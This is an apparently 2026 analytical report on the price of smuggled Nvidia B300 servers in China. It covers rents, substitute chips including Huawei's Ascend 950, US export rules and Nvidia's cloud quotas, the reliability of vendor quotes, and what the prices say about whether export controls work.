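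The resale value of a smuggled server is the hardest part of the calculation. A firm that needed a B300 server for one year could rent it for 2.28 million yuan. Buying would be cheaper only if the firm could sell the server a year later for more than 4.72 million yuan, or 67% of the April price. This was possible, since old Nvidia servers had recently gained value. But the price could fall quickly if Washington relaxed its rules, Beijing let in more H200s or Huawei produced more chips. Three years of rent would bring in 6.84 million yuan, slightly less than the April price, so an investor's profit would depend almost entirely on the server's resale value.

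Some large firms still tried to buy Nvidia servers. Leiphone's *B300半年涨三倍* (2026) (roughly "B300 triples in half a year"), an August article on a Chinese technology site, cites industry insiders who said one large technology company in eastern China was seeking perhaps more than 10,000 B300 servers. The company had reportedly told some suppliers to serve it first and to limit sales to a rival. By then, sellers were quoting more than 12 million yuan per server, or more than 120 billion yuan for 10,000. The article does not say how many servers the company received, so it is better evidence that firms wanted them than that they could get them.

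Renting servers inside China does not reduce the demand for smuggled ones, because somebody still has to buy them. The buyers are then data-centre operators instead of well-known technology companies, and the operators may have less business abroad to lose.

### Rental prices inside China

In 2024 the *Financial Times* found that Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100 GPUs ($0.75 per GPU-hour), while American ones charged about $10 ($1.25 per GPU-hour), according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. A later *Financial Times* survey found that this discount had disappeared by June 2026.

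Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a metal-price reporting company that now also covers computing, gives more detailed prices. The table combines its July and August reports with the April rent for the B300. The hourly rates assume eight cards per server and constant use.

| Server | Monthly rent, yuan | Yuan per card-hour |
|---|---|---|
| B300 (April) | Up to 190,000 | 32.5 |
| H200 (August) | 140,000 | 24.0 |
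| H100 (August) | 76,000 | 13.0 |
| Ascend 910B2, an older Huawei chip (July) | 15,000 | 2.6 |
| RTX 5090, a gaming card (August) | 11,500 | 2.0 |
| RTX 4090, an older gaming card (July) | About 7,000 | 1.2 |

SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026) lists the previous monthly rent as 120,000 to 135,000 yuan, so the rent was still rising in August. The H200 cost nearly twice as much to rent as the H100, although the two have the same peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. The H200's advantage is its memory, 141 gigabytes against 80, which lets it hold larger models and serve more users at once. Tenants were apparently paying for inference capacity more than for peak speed.

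The H100 figure is hard to reconcile with the *Financial Times* survey. At April's exchange rate, 13.0 yuan is $1.91. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 in October 2025. The Chinese offer, also for a minimum of one year, was about a fifth cheaper than SemiAnalysis' March figure from five months earlier. It was for one server in Zhejiang province and may not be typical. The reversal since 2024 is real, but it may not apply to every chip or contract.

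The Chinese rental market is hard to measure. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* quotes an SMM analyst who says hardware specifications were inconsistent, deals were scattered and buyers could not see what others had paid. SMM's new index converts rents for different chips into the price of equivalent H100 computing. It stood at 16.5 yuan (about $2.42) per card-hour on 20 November. The index covers machines on the Chinese mainland, including several types that are far less scarce than the B300.

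### The substitutes

| Substitute | Price | Inference | Training large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 servers | 200,000 yuan in late 2025, up to 600,000 by June 2026 | Good for small and medium models | Possible, but slow and hard to assemble at scale |
| RTX 6000 Pro cards | 50,000 yuan each in early 2026, up to 130,000 by June | Good for small services | Poor |
| Modified gaming cards | Server rents of about 7,000 to 12,000 yuan a month | Small models | Very poor |
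| Data centres abroad | About $7 per B300 GPU-hour in November | Good, with some delay for users in China | Good |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | No reliable public price | Good with suitable software | Partly demonstrated |

Inference is easier than training to move to weaker hardware because different users' requests are mostly independent. An operator can send one request to an old server in Shanghai and another to a gaming card in Sichuan. A firm cannot simply train a large model on whatever cards it finds. Thousands of chips work on the same model and must repeatedly combine their results, so a slow chip or connection holds up the rest.

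#### A100 servers

In late 2025 a B300 server cost as much as 20 A100 servers in China. At the April B300 price and an A100 price of 600,000 yuan, it cost as much as 12. A100 servers had become more expensive even relative to the B300, so a firm that switched to them saved less than it would have at the earlier price ratio.

An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters of DeepSeek-R1 at four bits each would take five A100s, compared with two B300s. The A100 also lacks hardware for the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that help newer GPUs produce tokens cheaply. It suits firms that run smaller models or already have software for it. Developers trained very large models on A100s, but they had thousands of identical machines in one place. A buyer in 2026 would have to assemble such a cluster from the remaining stock.

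#### Workstation and gaming cards

The RTX 6000 Pro is a workstation card made for engineers and designers, but it also runs AI models. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* describes it as popular with start-ups that deploy language models. US rules bar its export to China, so buyers there also get it on the black market. At the highest reported price, eight cards cost 1.04 million yuan, about a seventh the price of a B300 server.

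Each card has 96 gigabytes of memory, so a buyer pays about 1,350 yuan per gigabyte, against 3,040 for the B300. But the card reads its memory at about 1.8 terabytes a second, while SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* gives 8 terabytes a second for the B300, so the B300 can produce tokens much faster. The workstation cards also lack NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between GPUs, so they lose more time passing data to each other when several share a model.

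Gaming cards are even cheaper, and the *Financial Times* found that demand had spread to those that workshops can modify for inference. The RTX 5090 normally has 32 gigabytes of memory, so eight have 256 gigabytes in total, less than a single B300 GPU. These cards can run many small models well, but a model with hundreds of billions of parameters has to be split across many of them.

Rents for gaming cards rose less than the price of A100 servers. According to SMM (2026), RTX 4090 servers rented for a little over 6,000 yuan a month in October 2025 and about 7,000 in July 2026. Large clusters were out of stock, though single machines were still available. The shortage was worst for chips that can handle large models.

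#### Data centres abroad

A Chinese firm can also rent GPUs in another country. An operator in a place such as Malaysia buys the servers from an authorised supplier, and the Chinese firm contracts for some or all of the capacity, which its engineers use over the internet. The servers never enter China, the manufacturer supports them, and the firm can use large systems such as the 72-GPU racks that are difficult to smuggle.

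The practice was common in 2026. Liquid Compute's chief executive said cloud companies in Asia-Pacific were selling capacity to "Tencent and other companies", according to Stan. SMM, which began publishing rents for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia in September, called Southeast Asia the first stop for Chinese companies expanding abroad.

Training models abroad works well because a run lasts weeks, so a delay of a fraction of a second in sending commands makes no difference. Serving Chinese users from abroad is less convenient because each answer travels further and a company may be unwilling or legally unable to send sensitive customer data out of China.

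Renting abroad was also not cheap by late 2026. The foreign rate of $7.19 per GPU-hour was about 50% above the April rate in China, although Chinese rents may have risen too. Access also became less certain in November, when Washington began requiring licences for much of this business. That month, Nvidia also set its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese use, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

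### Huawei's Ascend 950

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, makes the most important domestic alternative. Its Ascend 950 series has two main versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, and the 950PR launched in March 2026. Huawei announced a speed of 2 petaFLOPS at 4-bit precision for the series, about a seventh of the B300's speed. Shan and Patel tested a 950PR for *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The chip they tested had 128 gibibytes of memory, less than half as much as a B300.

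#### Performance at DeepSeek

The best evidence of Huawei chips in real use comes from DeepSeek. On 1 December 2026 the company published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system was already handling substantial live traffic on the Ascend 950. In a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second.

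These are good speeds, but the workload was favourable. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2% of them from earlier requests. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (roughly "DeepSeek open-sources its Ascend inference code", 2026) reports that each chip took in 929,600 input tokens a second including the stored ones, but only 26,030 without them. A service whose users ask new questions each time would benefit much less from stored tokens.

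DeepSeek calculated that each Ascend 950DT earned about 117.9 yuan an hour at its off-peak prices. The 凤凰网 news article *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer* (2026) says this is about a third of what a top-tier chip would earn. DeepSeek did not name the chip it used for comparison, but according to the article, the published code suggests it was from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If so, a firm would need roughly three Ascend chips to replace one Blackwell GPU in this service.

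The same figures help explain why firms kept paying high prices for Nvidia hardware. If a Blackwell GPU earns three times as much as the 950DT, it brings in about 350 yuan an hour, more than ten times the 32.5 yuan rent. Real margins are smaller, because a company also pays for idle hours, staff, free users and model training, and few companies run their chips as efficiently as DeepSeek. But computing would have to become far more expensive before a busy service like this one lost money on each request.

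#### Software

Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and have to adapt them for Huawei's equivalent, CANN. According to Tom's Hardware, CANN trailed CUDA substantially, but in October, Shan and Patel called Huawei's software "already mature and well developed".

Both descriptions may be fair, because DeepSeek has unusually skilled engineers who can rewrite the most heavily used parts of a program for a new chip, while an ordinary company may find the same work too expensive. An engineer told 凤凰网 that adapting models to different domestic chips greatly increased the workload. DeepSeek's releases should reduce that work. In September it published Ascend versions of several basic software components, and the December release added the system that manages memory and schedules requests.

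Other Chinese chipmakers have also caught up on software. TrendForce reported that Huawei, Cambricon and others supported DeepSeek V4 on the day of its release in April. Previously, only Nvidia's chips had worked with a major model from the first day, and its competitors usually took months to add support.

#### Output

Huawei could not make enough of the new chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that output was limited and that large data-centre customers were still testing the 950PR around June. SMM's contacts expected the shortage of powerful chips to ease only in the fourth quarter, when telecommunications operators were due to start renting out Ascend 950 clusters.

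Manufacturing defects are part of the problem. Shan and Patel explain that only some of Huawei's processor and memory components meet the full specification. Huawei uses the weaker ones in less powerful versions of the chip instead of throwing them away. Counting every Ascend 950 as a full-strength model would therefore overstate the chips' total computing power.

Sales at smaller Chinese chipmakers were growing quickly from a low base. Third-quarter revenue at Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame added up to 7.8 billion yuan, according to figures in *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨* (roughly "Nvidia GPU rents rise") by 张 (2026), enough to buy about 1,100 B300 servers at the April price. Moore Threads' revenue was nearly 19 times that of a year earlier, but still only 1.55 billion yuan.

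Older Huawei chips were cheap and easy to find despite the shortage of B300s. Servers with the Ascend 910B2 rented for 13,500 to 15,000 yuan a month in July, and SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* reports that owners struggled to sell them. The only interested buyers were firms with empty data-centre space to fill.

#### Training on Huawei chips

Huawei has made less progress in training. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, Huawei said its chips had been used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version (Baptista, Reuters). Nobody outside the companies knows how large that part was (Quartz, 2026). DePue later found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the same model. Both could be true, since DeepSeek could have started training the model on Nvidia hardware and used Huawei's for a later stage.

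A Huawei-led group has since reported using Ascend chips for this later stage of training. According to Tom's Hardware, it post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on at least 1,000 of the older Ascend 910C chips. Post-training improves a model already trained on a vast collection of text, and it usually takes much less computing than that initial training. In DeepSeek's earlier tests, the 910C had reached about 60% of an H100's inference performance. The project shows that Ascend chips can work together on a very large model, but it doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia throughout training.

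In April the South China Morning Post wrote that the most advanced Chinese models still depended on American chips for training. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, possibly 2027. Their forecast depends on production as well as software.

### What Chinese developers said about the shortage

DeepSeek was unusually open about its lack of computing power. According to the South China Morning Post, it warned when it released V4 that it would have trouble serving enough requests until the second half of the year, when it expected Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. It also expected to lower the price of V4-Pro, the larger version, once Huawei produced more of the chips. The warning is credible evidence of a shortage because a company gains little from telling customers that its new product will be slow.

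Other developers rationed their services through prices. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Chinese AI companies had raised prices and withdrawn unlimited-use subscriptions. OpenAI and Anthropic had also raised prices and limited use. Chinese services were still much cheaper. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25 for their models. Chinese firms therefore had some room to pass on higher computing costs, but they might have lost customers who had chosen them for their low prices.

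The broker Dongwu Securities said only the largest cloud companies could get a reasonably adequate supply of high-end computing, according to Gasgoo's *Not Hype, the Compute Shortage Is Real*. Smaller cloud companies and developers of large models were far from having enough. In November, Xie Rendong, an executive at Tencent's cloud business, said demand was growing three times as fast as supply. Tencent sells computing, so he has an interest in describing it as scarce.

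Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* reports that Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, told the same conference that China had both a surplus and a shortage of computing power. He explained that training needs large clusters while inference needs small units, that many machines are busy at peak hours and idle at others, and that the regions with cheap electricity have few customers. The low rents for old Huawei servers support his view. Better scheduling could let some idle machines run inference, but it could not turn scattered old chips into a cluster for training a large model.

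## What has happened to the price since April 2026, and how reliable are the figures?

Quotes for a B300 server in China roughly tripled between April and late November 2026, from about $1 million to between $3 million and $3.4 million. Several news organisations reported rising prices over those seven months, so prices almost certainly rose. How high they went is much less certain, because the later figures are asking prices and buyers may have paid less.

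### Quotes from April to November

The highest quotes come from *The Washington Post*. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) summarises the newspaper's 25 November report that vendors in Shenzhen, a centre of China's electronics trade, were asking $3 million or more for a server. The price had been $2 million two months earlier, but that figure relies on one vendor's memory.

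| Date (2026) | Yuan | Dollars | Published by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 7 million | $1.0 million | Reuters | Four people in the industry |
| June | More than 8 million | More than $1.1 million | *Financial Times* | Several chip traders |
| August | More than 12 million | $1.8 million | Leiphone | Industry insiders |
| September | 13.6 million | $2 million | *The Washington Post* | One vendor's recollection in November |
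| Early November | 19 million | $2.8 million | TechRadar, Tom's Hardware | Press figure, probably from one source |
| 25 November | 20–23 million | $3.0–3.4 million | *The Washington Post* | Shenzhen vendors |

The first three prices were originally in yuan and the last three in dollars. The conversions use 6.8 yuan to the dollar, except for the June dollar figure, which is the newspaper's own. At that rate, 8 million yuan is nearly $1.2 million.

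The June price appears in many places, including TechSpot and Tom's Hardware's *Five year old Nvidia A100 servers triple in price in China*, but it comes from one set of interviews. A summary on OODA Loop gives a starting price of about $550,000, but the *Financial Times* gave 4 million yuan, or $589,000 by TechSpot's conversion. The summary may have confused the earlier Chinese price with the US one.

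The $2.8 million figure is harder to interpret. Udinmwen (2026) reported it on 7 November in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, and Downing reported it two days later. Both articles covered Nvidia's new limits on cloud companies, so they probably had the same source. One headline calls the sum a "markup" and the other the price of a "rack". A markup of that size would imply a total price of more than $3 million. A rack is a cabinet that can hold several servers, but four servers for $2.8 million would cost $700,000 each, well below the April price. The figure therefore most likely refers to one server.

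From the end of April to 25 November, the price rose by an average of 17% to 19% a month. The increase looks uneven. The price rose 50% between June and August, 13% between August and late September, and 40% over the next six weeks. Some of that unevenness must come from comparing prices from different sellers.

According to Leiphone's August headline, the price had tripled in half a year, which would put it near 4 million yuan in February. The *Financial Times* traders gave the same price for about December. If both are right, the price hardly moved over the winter, and most of the rise to 7 million yuan came between February and the end of April. The Supermicro indictment could then explain more of the rise, but this timing relies on a headline, which is weak evidence for dates.

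### The May guidance and the summer rise

BIS guidance issued on 31 May restated the licence requirement for Chinese companies that buy chips abroad. TechSpot notes that the requirement also covers foreign buyers whose parent company is based in a restricted country. Sellers who had treated a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary as a local customer could no longer claim they had misunderstood the rule.

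A subsidiary that lost its supplier could rent from another one abroad, or its parent could buy smuggled servers in China. Buying smuggled servers would have raised prices in China, but the quotes show no sudden rise, with the June price only about 14% above April's. The price had jumped to 12 million yuan by August. The guidance is one of several possible causes of that jump, along with growing demand for AI services.

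The guidance did not stop Chinese firms from renting B300s in foreign-owned data centres. By 31 August Washington was considering limits on these rentals too, according to Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*. The prospect of limits gave Chinese firms a reason to secure servers at home before they lost access to those abroad, and vendors a reason to hold on to their stock. This may help explain why the price rose so quickly in the autumn.

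### Nvidia's quota for cloud companies

Nvidia introduced limits of its own before the government did. On 3 November the *Financial Times* reported that it had told cloud companies to sell no more than 49% of their services to Chinese customers. According to Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026), the newspaper had five sources. The quota applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on by word of mouth. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026) (roughly "Nvidia has limited cloud providers' cooperation with China") adds that it covered all of Nvidia's customers, not only data centres in Asia. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

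Because the quota is unwritten, it can be interpreted in more than one way. "Services" could mean GPUs or sales, and Udinmwen describes the threshold as a share of revenue. If an operator rents 45% of its GPUs to Chinese firms at $8 an hour and the rest to other customers at $6, it meets a quota based on GPUs but breaks one based on sales, because Chinese customers provide 52% of its revenue.

The quota could have raised prices in Shenzhen without directly reducing the number of servers there, because a Chinese developer that planned to rent more capacity abroad in 2027 now had to compete for a limited share of it. But the $2.8 million figure appeared only four days after the news of the quota, so either cloud companies and their customers had known about the quota for some time, or the price had already risen for other reasons.

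### The November rule

BIS announced a much stricter measure on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). This ended most of the licence-free sales that smugglers' front companies had relied on.

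The rule also limits remote access to GPUs in data centres abroad. Garcia Herrero writes that a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to serve firms headquartered in China, and that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. Another provision requires chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung to get licences for chips designed in China or the four South-East Asian countries, but this matters more to Chinese chip designers than to the trade in B300 servers.

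Published accounts differ on the timing. Stan, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that data centres in the five countries that supply significant computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days to get their licences, a period that ends on 17 February 2027 if counted from 19 November. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), a Bloomberg article in The Business Times, describes a worldwide clampdown on remote access as still to come. The accounts are consistent if new shipments needed licences immediately, while data centres had time to deal with their existing Chinese customers. In that case, Chinese firms still had much of their rented capacity when the Shenzhen vendors gave their quotes, and the record prices partly reflected the capacity buyers expected to lose.

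Even so, the rule cannot explain most of the autumn increase. The price rose from about $2 million in late September to $2.8 million by 7 November, nine days before the BIS announcement. If those figures are roughly right, between 57% and 80% of the rise from late September to the late-November quotes came before the announcement.

#### How sellers responded

Some sellers went further than the rule required. By 26 November they had told cloud companies that they would supply no Nvidia chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). For these sellers' customers, the permitted Chinese share had fallen from 49% to zero in about three weeks. Malaysia's government told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the US rule, and The Business Times reports that banks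 were asking clients to say who was using their chips.

Nvidia also told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Reuters summary of another *Financial Times* report, carried in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The *Financial Times*' three sources could not say whether the halt would be temporary, but Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) described it on 1 December as a temporary suspension.

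While the halt lasts, it deprives both smugglers and honest operators in those countries of new servers. Other routes remain open, including the one from Japan that *Caijing*'s broker used in the spring.

### Spare servers abroad

While vendors in Shenzhen were asking record prices, sellers elsewhere were trying to get rid of B300s. Three people told CNBC that an unusually large number of Nvidia GPUs, including thousands of B300s, had come up for sale (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Two of them said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. The third, Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge to the new rule and said one seller had given it as the reason.

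Rents also fell, with Liquid Compute's index for the B300 dropping 7% between the end of October and 24 November. The company's chief executive, Ronit Jain, told Bloomberg that Asian cloud companies with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were trying to find buyers for it in the United States. Data centres in South-East Asia are especially exposed to a loss of tenants because the share that companies build for their own use is only 16%, against 48% in the United States, according to The Business Times.

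This softening was mild, and rent in late November was still 58% higher than a year earlier. It may have begun before the rule, since Jain said prices had risen steadily and then started to fall in October. Jain and Duhamel run businesses that match buyers and sellers of computing, so stories about spare capacity are good advertising for them.

Stan cites a Taiwanese newspaper in which supply-chain sources said new B300 orders were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. A server ordered on 25 November would arrive between late May and early September 2027. Resellers can still have spare servers, because the delays affect only new orders, and they can sell them to buyers who would otherwise wait until summer.

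### Did the border keep the prices apart?

A trader who bought a server in Malaysia for $550,000 and sold it in Shenzhen for $3 million would make almost $2.5 million before expenses. In April the difference was $475,000. If servers were easy to move across the Chinese border, traders would move them until the two prices were close. Either servers were hard to get across the border, or vendors in Shenzhen had not yet adjusted their quotes to the supply abroad.

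If the border was keeping the Chinese and Malaysian markets separate, the November rule could have moved their prices in opposite directions. Chinese firms that could no longer rent B300s in Malaysia would look for computing power at home and push up the price there. The machines would stay in Malaysia without tenants, and rents there would fall.

The longer price history supports this explanation. B300 rents abroad rose by 58% in a year, while the price of a server in China rose to more than five times its late-2025 level. Rents and purchase prices need not move together exactly, but a difference this large suggests that buyers in China were in a separate market. By early November, before the resale wave, a server in China already cost about five times the US price. That gap had been growing since the spring, so a delay of a few weeks in updating quotes cannot explain it.

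Delay may still explain why the spare servers had no visible effect in Shenzhen. The rule was only six days old when *The Washington Post* published its quotes, and its reporter must have gathered them earlier. Smugglers would also have needed time to arrange shipments, and vendors with a server in stock had little reason to cut prices because of machines that might never arrive.

There were probably too few spare servers to matter much. Five thousand B300 GPUs would fill only 625 servers, while one Chinese technology company was reportedly looking for more than 10,000 in August. Even if smugglers had brought every spare server into China, the price might have fallen only slightly.

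One offer from December is harder to reconcile with the Shenzhen quotes. Amir (2026), in *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*, reported that the reseller was offering the servers to buyers in Russia. A Chinese company with servers in Malaysia would probably send them to Shenzhen if it could sell them there for $3 million each. The reseller may have thought the route to China too risky, or found Russian buyers who would pay as much. Another possibility is that few buyers in Shenzhen were paying $3 million.

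A Shenzhen vendor named Cheng told *The Washington Post* that Russians and Iranians had bought from him for four or five years, according to Shalev. The Shenzhen price therefore also reflects demand from other countries under US restrictions, though nobody knows how much.

On balance, the border explains the size of the gap better than delay does. If Shenzhen quotes fell over the winter with no change in the rules, that would suggest delay had mattered more than it now appears.

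### How far to trust the quotes

A vendor who asks a stranger for $3.4 million may accept much less from a regular customer who wants ten servers. *The Washington Post* could not authenticate the hardware it saw, so some machines may have been used, incomplete or fake. Some sellers may not have the server they advertise, which is also possible with the online listings that CNAS counted. Such sellers lose little by naming a high price.

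#### Differences between machines and terms

The quoted prices may be for different products. The *Financial Times* gave the price of Nvidia's own DGX B300, but many smuggled servers come from partners such as Supermicro and can have different processors, storage or network cards. A price may also include delivery, installation or a repair guarantee from a local workshop.

The whole range in the late-November quotes could come from some vendors including 13% value-added tax and others leaving it out, since $3 million plus the tax is $3.39 million. If every November quote included tax and the April one did not, the pre-tax increase since April would be 159% to 194%, instead of 193% to 232%.

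#### Rents and other prices as a check

At the foreign rent of $7.19 per GPU-hour, a B300 server in constant use brings in about $42,000 a month, so a buyer who paid $3 million would need nearly six years to recover the price. In mainland China, the server would rent for about 240,000 yuan a month at the November level of SMM's rental index, if each B300 GPU counts as two and a half H100s, and would take seven years to pay for itself. Few investors would wait that long to recover the price of a server that Nvidia refuses to repair.

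A company that runs its own AI service might do much better than one that rents the server out. At the earnings rate DeepSeek has published, eight Blackwell GPUs in constant use could bring in $3 million in about ten months, before costs. The quoted prices therefore make most sense for a few successful AI companies that cannot get enough computing power any other way, and little sense for rental businesses.

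The risk of smuggling is also too small to explain the price by itself. A smuggler who paid $550,000 for each server and sold those that got through for $3 million would break even after losing about 82 out of every 100, if the lost servers were the only penalty. Losses on that scale would be hard to hide. If buyers really paid $3 million, most of the margin was probably profit from scarcity.

The few documented prices are for hardware other than the B300. The price in Northwestern Polytechnical University's October tender for H200 cards was roughly double the typical $30,000. B300 quotes in November were at least five times the US price. But the H200 is a weak guide to the B300, because Washington licensed the H200 for China.

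#### What survives these doubts

None of these problems is likely to explain the whole increase. Even if buyers in April paid the full 7 million yuan (about $1 million) and buyers in late November paid 30% less than the lowest quote (about $2.1 million), the price would still have doubled. Each dated quote is also higher than the one before it, even though the quotes come from different sellers and publications.

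Press coverage could exaggerate the trend, since a record price makes a better story than a discount. The sources also changed. The April figure came from four people in the industry, the June figure from several traders, and the November figures from vendors quoting prices to a reporter. Those vendors had more reason to name a high price than a broker describing the market in general. A cautious estimate for late November would therefore be about $2 million to $3.4 million.

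### The China premium at different US prices

The China premium also depends on what the server costs in the United States. The *Financial Times* gave a typical US price of about $400,000 in June. Reuters' sources had said about $550,000 in April, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told *The Washington Post* in November that it was $500,000 to $600,000. Different configurations and discounts could explain much of the range. The table shows the premium as a share of each US price.

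| Quote | US price $400,000 | US price $500,000 | US price $550,000 | US price $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, $1.02 million | 156% | 105% | 86% | 71% |
| June, $1.18 million | 194% | 135% | 114% | 96% |
| September, $2.0 million | 400% | 300% | 264% | 233% |
| November, $3.0 million | 650% | 500% | 445% | 400% |
| November, $3.4 million | 750% | 580% | 518% | 467% |

The percentage premium is very sensitive to the US price, but the premium in dollars has become less sensitive to it. Raising the US price from $400,000 to $600,000 reduces the dollar premium for the lower November quote by about 8%, from $2.6 million to $2.4 million. In the April calculation, the same change reduces it by almost a third, from about $625,000 to $425,000.

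*Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the November quotes as a "5x to 6x markup". Dividing $3 million by Chan's two prices gives those multiples, but $3.4 million is 6.8 times his lower price and 8.5 times the price in the *Financial Times*. Calling the multiples markups is also wrong, since a server that costs five times as much has a markup of 400%, not 500%.

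Comparing the premium over time requires the same US price for each date. With Reuters' $550,000 for both April and June, the premium rose from 86% to 114%. Switching to the *Financial Times*' $400,000 for June would make the rise look much larger, from 86% to 194%.

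## Does a high black-market price show that export controls work?

A high black-market price is good evidence that Nvidia hardware is scarce in China, but much weaker evidence that export controls slow Chinese AI, because Chinese firms can also rent chips abroad, switch to Huawei chips or get by with less computing power.

### The argument from price

In its April item, Semafor treated soaring demand for the B300 as a sign of the "toll" that US restrictions had taken on China's technology industry. That reading assumes that enforcement raises the price of a smuggled server, that each yuan buys less computing when the price is higher, and that less computing slows Chinese AI.

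Enforcement probably raised the price after March 2026, although growing demand and stalled H200 shipments also contributed. The American and Chinese governments are both working against the trade, as Allum Bokhari points out in a *New York Post* opinion piece excerpted in RealClearPolitics' *Nvidia Chips Now the World's Most Lucrative Black Market* (2026). Chinese customs kept most H200s out of the mainland, so Beijing is responsible for part of the shortage.

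A buyer with a fixed budget gets less computing when the price rises. A firm with 700 million yuan (about $102 million) could buy 175 B300 servers at 4 million yuan each in late 2025, but only 100 at 7 million yuan in April 2026. The table also includes the lowest price Shenzhen vendors were quoting in late November. The last column shows how much of the budget goes to the China premium, assuming 6.83 yuan to the dollar and a US server price of $500,000 in 2025 and $550,000 in 2026.

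| Price per server | Servers | GPUs | Spent on the China premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million yuan | 175 | 1,400 | 102 million yuan |
| 7 million yuan | 100 | 800 | 324 million yuan |
| 20 million yuan | 35 | 280 | 569 million yuan |

An American firm with the same money could have bought 186 servers in April.

Firms can raise their budgets, though. A firm that raised its spending to 1.225 billion yuan in April would still have got 175 servers, and Chinese AI services were growing fast enough for some firms to do that. A price rise also affects only new purchases, so a firm that already has 1,000 servers and adds 100 instead of 175 ends the year with 6% less computing than it had planned. The loss becomes serious only if prices stay high for several years while American competitors keep buying.

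Supporters of export controls have written most about the third premise. In June 2026 testimony on the Hudson Institute's website, David Feith argued that scale matters more and more in frontier AI, because developers need vast computing power to train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. Lennart Heim's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) makes the more modest claim that export controls "do not create absolute barriers" but impose burdens that have substantially slowed China's progress.

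US senators apply a stricter standard than Heim. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing on 3 December 2026 by saying that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Elizabeth Warren said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. Scott's standard would count any black market as a failure, whatever its prices, while Heim's would count one where a server costs five times the US price as a partial success.

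### Open sale in Shenzhen

Political Wire's *Top Nvidia Chips Are Still Being Sold in China* (2026) quotes *The Washington Post* describing the trade in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market as "open defiance of U.S. export controls". Controls this easy to flout seem not to be working.

But US officials have no power over shopkeepers in Shenzhen, where selling the servers is legal. They can only make it harder for servers to get there. Servers can also be on open sale and still be severely short in supply, because a vendor may have one machine for 20 million yuan when a developer needs 375 of them for a training run.

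The quantity of smuggled hardware is a bigger problem for defenders of the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that figure means the power drawn by the servers themselves, it would be enough for about 100,000 B300 servers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

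The China premium was only about 17% at that time, when smuggling was heavy. This somewhat supports using the price as a rough indicator of enforcement, but it is only one observation.

### Profits for smugglers

High prices also reward smugglers. In the budget example, they sell 43% fewer servers in April than in late 2025, but their total markup over the US price more than triples.

Supporters of the controls can reply that money spent on brokers does not buy GPUs. To them, the premium is like a tax on Chinese AI, and it doesn't matter much who collects it. But the proceeds also pay for more smuggling. A $100,000 bribe per server would have taken the whole margin in late 2025. At the November quotes it would take about 4%, so a smuggler could afford to bribe several people along the route.

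Enforcement that deterred traders in April may therefore be too weak at November's prices. To keep the trade equally unattractive, US officials would have to raise the chance of getting caught, or the penalty, about as fast as the margin grows.

### Huawei and self-reliance

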